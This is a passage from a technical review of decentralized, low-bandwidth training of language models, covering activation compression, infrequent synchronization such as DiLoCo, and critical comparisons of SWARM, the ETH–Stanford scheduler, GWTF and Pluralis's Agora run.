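These figures hardly support their conclusion that 8-bit activations give high performance whatever the details of the architecture. On the T4s, an ordinary Transformer reached less than half the possible speed, and most of the good result depends on sharing. The faster A100s did worse in both cases because they finish computing sooner and then wait for data.

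By the paper's estimate, keeping a T4 in the middle stage fully busy takes about 320 Mbps of upload and 400 Mbps of download even with sharing, plus roughly another 100 Mbps for averaging and other traffic. The main run supposedly had less than 200 Mbps, so either its GPUs were idle part of the time or some links were faster than that.

### Compressing the changes in activations

Wang, Yuan and colleagues in the ETH–Stanford group took compression further in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* (2022), a companion to the scheduling paper. They wanted to send activations with only 2 to 4 bits per number.

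Directly rounding the activations that coarsely led to worse models in the tests, and sometimes training failed to converge. Rounding errors can cancel out on average and still bias the gradient, because the later layers are not linear. For example, if a stage sends 3 as 2 half the time and as 4 the other half, the average is right. But if the next stage squares what it receives, it gets 10 on average instead of 9.

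Their method, AQ-SGD, sends changes instead. The first time a training example comes up, the machine sends its activations in full and both machines keep a copy, $m$. When the same example returns in a later pass through the data, with new activations $a$, the sender transmits only the rounded difference $Q(a-m)$, and both machines update their copies:

$$m \leftarrow m + Q(a-m)$$

As training converges, the activations change less from one pass to the next. The same few bits then cover a smaller range, so the errors shrink too.

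Wang and colleagues tested this on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they cut the bandwidth from 10 Gbps to 100 Mbps, training without compression slowed down more than sevenfold. With 3-bit activations and 6-bit backward gradients, it slowed by a factor of 1.18. They expected nearly data-center speed over real long-distance networks, but they limited only the bandwidth in their tests, and long delays might have changed the results.

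The "guarantees" in the title refer to a proof that AQ-SGD converges at the same rate as ordinary training, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof is fairly loose. One of its constants grows with the number of training examples, and for very large models the simple bound would require about 16 bits per number, far more than the experiments needed.

AQ-SGD doesn't reduce communication the first time it processes an example, so it suits fine-tuning, where the model sees a small dataset several times, much better than pretraining on a huge dataset in a single pass. Storing the old activations also took about a terabyte for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

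*CocktailSGD* (2023), by several of the same researchers, also deals with fine-tuning and combines three kinds of compression. It picks a random subset of the numbers to be sent, keeps only the largest of those, and rounds them to a few bits. This shrank the data up to 117-fold without hurting convergence, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. At 500 Mbps, training took only about 1.2 times as long as on a data-center network.

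### GPT-JT and skipped synchronization

GPT-JT is the best-known use of infrequent synchronization in the ETH–Stanford work. Together made it by training GPT-J, a model from the open research collective EleutherAI, on another 3.53 billion tokens in two phases.

The first phase of GPT-JT's training used 2.62 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text, with a training objective called UL2. An ordinary GPT model processes each token using only the tokens before it, but UL2 let GPT-JT use context from both directions across the whole prompt. The second phase used 0.92 billion tokens: 55 percent from the Pile, 20 percent each from Natural-Instructions and P3 (two collections of tasks written as instructions), and 5 percent from examples with worked-out reasoning.

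Four data-parallel workers shared the training. By Together's count, averaging at every step would have meant 633 terabytes of traffic per machine. The model card on Hugging Face makes it possible to check this. It gives a batch of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the run had about 27,000 steps, with 23.5 gigabytes of traffic in each. That is close to two bytes sent and two received for every one of the model's six billion parameters. "Machine" must then mean a worker with a complete copy of the model, perhaps a whole pipeline, since the card mentions both data and pipeline parallelism. At 1 Gbps the traffic would take

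$$\frac{633\times10^{12}\times 8\text{ bits}}{10^{9}\text{ bits per second}}\approx 5.06\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx 1{,}407\text{ hours}$$

or almost two months. Together's own figure is 1,440 hours.

Together cut this to 12.7 terabytes, or about 28 hours, mainly through local training, in which workers take steps on their own and skip the averaging at random. Skipping alone would explain the fiftyfold reduction if workers averaged about once in 50 steps, but Together doesn't give the rate. It also mentions an optimizer derived from its earlier research, which may have contributed. Together says the added training time was less than 50 percent.

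Local training approximates averaging gradients at every step. If workers start from identical parameters and take one plain gradient step each, averaging their parameters gives the same result as averaging their gradients. From the second step on, each worker computes its gradient at a slightly different point, and the copies drift apart. There was already some evidence that fine-tuning tolerates this drift. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on workers that didn't communicate until they averaged their parameters once at the end, and matched the usual method.

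On RAFT, a benchmark of practical text-classification tasks, GPT-JT beat most of the models it was compared with, including some with more than 100 billion parameters. The Decoder placed it just behind OpenAI's InstructGPT "davinci v2", which had 175 billion parameters. This was impressive for an open model in 2022, but it is weak evidence for the training method, because much of the improvement over GPT-J may have come from the instruction data. Together's announcement includes no comparison with a copy trained on the same data with full synchronization.

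GPT-JT is not evidence for the tasklet scheduler either. Its announcement and model card don't mention using the scheduler, and Together's post about the scheduling paper mentions GPT-JT only when discussing problems "beyond scheduling".

### DiLoCo

A year after GPT-JT, infrequent synchronization got the form in which most people now use it. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, applied it to pretraining. Each of $k$ workers starts from the same parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and takes up to several hundred steps on its own data with AdamW, a standard optimizer, which brings it to $\theta_i^{(t)}$. The workers then average how far they have moved:

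$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}-\theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

DiLoCo treats $\Delta^{(t)}$ as a gradient and passes it to a second, outer optimizer with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the new one. Subtracting $\Delta^{(t)}$ directly from the old parameters would just average the workers' models. With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

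The method is simple and combines easily with compression. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) used it over links of 0.5 to 4 Gbps, with about 38 minutes of local work between synchronizations. They reported 400 times less traffic than ordinary data parallelism. Synchronizing every 100 steps, the interval Epoch AI gives, accounts for a factor of 100, and sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones accounts for the other factor of 4.

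DiLoCo uses computing power less efficiently as the number of workers rises. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with 10,000 workers, but if that trend continued, they would need about six times as much computation as a data center to train an equally good model.

Researchers have since refined DiLoCo. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) synchronized one part of the model at a time, using 4-bit numbers, while training continued. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* sent as little as 1 to 3 percent of the values, at 2 bits each, and still outperformed DiLoCo at full precision. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) let the copies of the model differ slightly instead of averaging them exactly, so machines spent less time waiting.

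All of these methods reduce the averaging traffic, but not the traffic from a pipeline's activations, which have to move for every micro-batch. A model too large for one participant's hardware therefore still needs something like SWARM's measures. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has found a stronger method, Protocol Models, which restricts the activations to a small subspace and makes them up to 100 times smaller.

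## Results, direct comparisons and citations

Yuan and colleagues report that their system trains up to 4.8 times faster than a leading data-center system. *SWARM Parallelism* reports a very different kind of test, in which training ran for four weeks on 400 cheap, preemptible GPUs.

### Sixty-four GPUs on a throttled network

Yuan and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on 64 V100 GPUs under five network conditions. In the first two, the GPUs used a data center's normal network. For the other three, the group measured connections between Amazon's regions over the public internet, then throttled the links between its own GPUs to match.

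| Case | GPUs | Links between sites or servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, on demand | 8 servers with 8 each | 25 Gbps |
| Data center, spare capacity | 4 servers with 4 each, 32 with 1 | 10 Gbps |
| Two data centers | 32 in Ohio, 32 in Virginia | 1.12 Gbps, 10 ms |
| Four US regions | Single GPUs | 1.0–1.3 Gbps, 10–70 ms |
| Eight regions worldwide | Single GPUs | 0.3–1.3 Gbps, 10–250 ms |

The baselines were Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which are systems for training large models in data centers. In the worldwide case, the new system was up to 4.8 times faster than Megatron and 3.6 times faster than DeepSpeed. In the other cases, it was 1.2 to 2.5 times faster.

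Part of the 4.8-times speedup over Megatron comes from how the work was placed. Megatron has no scheduler for unequal links, so the group ran it with the same random layouts it used when testing its own system without the scheduler. If the scheduler's maximum gain of 2.7 times came from the same configuration, everything else, including the overlap of sending and computing, contributed a factor of about 1.8.

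The group also searched for Megatron's best settings, but only considered up to 8 pipeline stages and 8 parallel pipelines. Megatron can also split individual layers between GPUs, but this works badly over slow links. Without that option, 8 stages with 8 pipelines was the only allowed combination that used all 64 GPUs, so the group never tried others, such as 16 stages with 4 pipelines.

In their introduction and results, Yuan and colleagues say their worldwide setup was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than Megatron and DeepSpeed in a data center. At the start of the evaluation, they give a range of 1.7 to 2.3 times. They don't explain the difference, so the wider range is safer to quote. Either result would be impressive for a network up to 100 times slower. However, both ranges compare the group's software on a slow network with other people's software on a fast one, so they don't isolate the network's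 effect on speed.

The group also did not train the model to convergence. It ran partial training to confirm that intermediate results matched, and argued that speed was the only thing left to compare. That argument is reasonable for a system that does the same calculations as a data center. But partial training does not show whether the system could run for weeks, which would have required the fault tolerance that the paper left to future work.

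A smaller experiment used real long-distance links without throttling. The group rented 32 A40 GPUs at two sites, in the central and eastern United States, with 22 milliseconds of delay and about 3.8 Gbps between them. The small model, deepened to 40 layers, ran at 27.4 percent of the GPUs' theoretical peak. Models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters reached 26.4 and 29.7 percent. The system therefore worked outside the simulation and with larger models, but the connection was more than ten times faster than the slowest links in the worldwide case.

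### SWARM's four-week run

*SWARM Parallelism* describes a test of whether its method lets a model learn normally. The Hivemind group trained its 1.01-billion-parameter model with shared layers on the Pile, using 400 preemptible machines with one T4 GPU each. As a baseline, it trained the same model with ordinary data parallelism on 128 A100s. Both runs lasted about four weeks, and their learning curves were similar.

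The result concerns learning rather than speed. By the paper's estimates of ideal throughput, 128 A100s could process about three times as many samples per second as 400 T4s. The similar curves are still useful evidence because SWARM's updates arrived one step late and its machines joined and left during training, with the number online probably varying a good deal. In a separate scaling test, throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 128, the most the group could reliably keep for a long time.

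The group also tested speed on 16 V100s with 500 Mbps connections. It compared its system mainly with GPipe, a conventional pipeline system with fixed routes, and also with ZeRO-Offload, in which each machine runs the whole model and keeps what doesn't fit on the GPU in ordinary memory. The table gives the minutes each system needed to process 6,250 sequences, first on a local network and then with about 100 milliseconds of added latency.

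| Model | SWARM | GPipe | ZeRO-Offload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, width 4,096 | 44 → 48 | 40 → 109 | 34 → 34 |
| Four layers, GPT-3 width | 168 → 187 | 165 → 218 | 273 → 273 |
| SWARM's own, shared layers | 432 → 453 | 420 → 602 | 372 → 372 |

Without latency, GPipe was slightly faster than SWARM. With latency, SWARM slowed by 5 to 11 percent and GPipe by 33 to 171 percent. SWARM slowed less because its GPUs could process other queued micro-batches during the delays.

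ZeRO-Offload was faster than SWARM on two of the three models, including the one that the group designed for SWARM. Its averaging took longer, but on that model with added latency the difference was only about four minutes per batch, while it saved 81 minutes of processing. On these figures, SWARM would be faster there only with batches below roughly 290 sequences. Offloading needs a lot of ordinary memory, though, with 190 gigabytes per machine for the GPT-3-sized layers.

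All 16 machines were identical and reliable, because the rival systems could not have trained with machines dropping out. The test therefore did not include the mixed, unreliable machines for which the group built SWARM.

### Why the headline numbers can't be ranked

The global scheduler's 4.8-fold speedup over Megatron and SWARM's 2.3-fold speedup over GPipe with layers of width 4,096 come from tests that differ in almost everything that affects those numbers. The larger speedup is therefore not evidence that the global scheduler is better.

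| | Yuan and colleagues | SWARM's long run | SWARM's speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Megatron, DeepSpeed | Data parallelism on 128 A100s | GPipe, ZeRO-Offload |
| Hardware | 64 V100s | 400 T4s | 16 V100s |
| Network | 0.3–1.3 Gbps worldwide | Under 200 Mbps | 500 Mbps |
| Model | Standard GPT, 24–40 layers | Shared layers | Four wide layers, or shared layers |
| Measure | Operations per second | Learning curves | Minutes per batch |

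The efficiency percentages can't be compared. The 27.4 percent from the A40 experiment is a share of the GPUs' theoretical peak, which no real training run reaches. The SWARM group's utilization figures, such as 82 percent for GPT-3-sized layers, are the share of time a GPU was running the model at all. *SWARM Parallelism* warns against mixing the two measures.

### A later paper with both as baselines

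Blagoev and colleagues used SWARM and the system of Yuan and colleagues, which they call DT-FM, as baselines for their own router, GWTF, but never in the same test. They compared GWTF with SWARM at three levels of churn, and with DT-FM only when there was no churn. For the DT-FM comparison, they used a GPipe setup with DT-FM's plan for placing the work, rather than the whole system.

Each cell below gives the average time per micro-batch in minutes, first for SWARM and then for GWTF. The churn percentage is the chance that a machine crashes or rejoins in each iteration.

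| Model and machines | No churn | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-like, equal memory | 0.53 / 0.58 | 1.26 / 1.01 | 1.76 / 1.17 |
| Llama-like, unequal memory | 1.59 / 1.15 | 4.53 / 2.45 | 5.36 / 3.47 |
| GPT-like, equal memory | 0.68 / 0.37 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 1.92 / 1.32 |
| GPT-like, unequal memory | 1.40 / 1.18 | 3.50 / 2.63 | 5.30 / 3.16 |

GWTF was faster in every case except one, but the results with churn are very noisy. SWARM's time of 5.30 minutes, for example, has a standard deviation of 4.99 minutes. On the Llama-like model with equal memory, SWARM also completed more micro-batches per iteration at 20 percent churn than at 10 percent, which only chance variation would explain.

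The churn in this comparison was also extreme. Avraham and colleagues report 607 departures among about 60 volunteer machines over some 55,000 training steps in the Agora run. That works out to a chance of about 0.02 percent that a given machine leaves at a given step, roughly 500 times lower than in the milder setting here. A run like Agora's is closer to the first column, where SWARM's results were mixed.

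Tests against GWTF allow only an indirect comparison of SWARM and DT-FM. DT-FM's plan took about 14 percent less time than GWTF. With no churn and equal memory, SWARM took 9 percent less time than GWTF on the Llama-like model and 84 percent more on the GPT-like one. The comparison therefore depends on the model, and the DT-FM test also arranged its machines differently. DT-FM is plausibly faster on stable, identical machines because it optimizes the whole layout in advance, but these tests don't establish that.

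### Two claims to be first

Each group claimed a first, and the claims partly overlap. The SWARM paper submitted to ICLR 2022 already included such a claim. In the 2023 version of *SWARM Parallelism*, the group says that, to its knowledge, SWARM is the first decentralized algorithm able to train models with billions of parameters on unequal, unreliable machines with slow connections. In June 2022, Yuan and colleagues claimed the first study of training large foundation models with model parallelism (splitting the model between machines) in a decentralized setting over a heterogeneous network.

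The SWARM claim depends on the words "heterogeneous" and "unreliable". The scheduling paper doesn't contradict it, because its system needed identical GPUs that stayed online. Bamboo, a 2022 system for training large models on preemptible machines, was more similar to SWARM. *SWARM Parallelism* distinguishes the two partly on the grounds that Bamboo considered only identical machines.

The claim by Yuan and colleagues is harder to defend as worded. It leaves out scheduling and measured links, and the SWARM submission had already described pipeline training over slow, uneven connections. It would be much easier to defend the narrower claim that they worked out how to place a split model using the speed of every link between the machines.

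The citations changed from one version to the next.

| Date | Text | Earlier work it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2022 | SWARM, ICLR submission | Predates the scheduling paper |
| 2022 | Scheduling paper, NeurIPS version | Learning@home and DeDLOC, but not SWARM |
| November 2022 | Together's GPT-JT announcement | lo-fi and ProxSkip; no mention of Hivemind |
| June 2023 | Scheduling paper, revised | Adds SWARM |
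| July 2023 | SWARM, ICML version | The scheduling paper and AQ-SGD |

The June 2023 revision is slightly inconsistent. Its related-work section says that SWARM adapted pipeline parallelism for open collaborations, but its introduction still says that earlier decentralized training used either pure data parallelism or alternative architectures. The claim to be first is also unchanged.

The ICML version of *SWARM Parallelism* cites the scheduling paper in three places and credits it with showing how much global scheduling can achieve. It also says this works "even with heterogeneous hardware", which is true of the network links but not of the GPUs.

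GPT-JT's acknowledgments include lo-fi and ProxSkip, a 2022 algorithm that skips communication at random. Both are relevant because GPT-JT's training skipped synchronizations. Learning@home and SWARM, which are not acknowledged, address a different problem. These omissions do not show what anyone knew or intended.

### How the groups came together

By early 2023, members of both groups had co-authored a paper on running models rather than training them. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a single GPU can run a language model far too large for its memory by moving data between the GPU, the computer's main memory and disk. Its authors include Max Ryabinin from the Hivemind group and Binhang Yuan, Beidi Chen, Percy Liang, Christopher Ré and Ce Zhang from the ETH–Stanford group.

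Ryabinin, the Hivemind papers' main author, later joined Together. Zhang, Liang and Ré had co-founded the company, which developed alongside the ETH and Stanford research.

### What later systems kept

Agora, the 2026 system from Pluralis, is based mainly on the Hivemind line of work. It keeps SWARM's routing, the trainers without GPUs and the distributed hash table. The Agora paper, by Avraham and colleagues, doesn't cite the scheduling paper.

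The ETH–Stanford work is now used more as a way of calculating costs. Blagoev and colleagues built a router that uses its link costs and, like its scheduler, tries to make the slowest connection as fast as possible. The cost model is therefore now part of a system that handles churn.

Agora changes how SWARM routes backward passes. SWARM can send a backward pass to any machine in a stage because all of them hold identical parameters. Agora's machines take optimizer steps independently and average only 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps, so their copies drift apart. Running a backward pass on a different machine from the one that ran the forward pass therefore produces a slightly wrong gradient. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, this left the training loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, a large gap. To avoid this, Agora returns each micro-batch to the machines that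 handled its forward pass whenever they are available.

Hash table operations on Pluralis's own machines also took nine to ten times longer when volunteers joined, because requests now passed through distant home computers. Latency seemed to matter more than bandwidth. Among volunteers who met the 200 Mbps minimum, those with more bandwidth did no more work per minute, while those with the longest delays completed about 40 percent fewer micro-batches than those with the shortest. The distant volunteers also tended to have slower GPUs, so latency explains only part of that gap.

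The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. It used the combined theoretical computing power of its GPUs 63 percent as efficiently as a data-center cluster of H100s training a model of similar size. Its training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run with the same compression. The centralized run's loss was slightly lower, but that run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps.

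The run depended on Pluralis, however. About 60 of the 330 volunteer machines were online at once. Pluralis ran 44 more machines, including every machine for the first and last stages, and only its machines computed the averages. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized, although they want later versions to work without central coordination.

Of the 612 computers or networks that asked to join Pluralis's run, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage because every extra copy of a stage is another one that can drift.

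The run used about $3.1\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure that Yuan and colleagues give for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Epoch AI's 2025 assessment found that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading data-center runs. It also found that the computation used in internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading runs. If both rates held, the gap would close in around five years, but internet runs would have to coordinate far more machines than Agora did.
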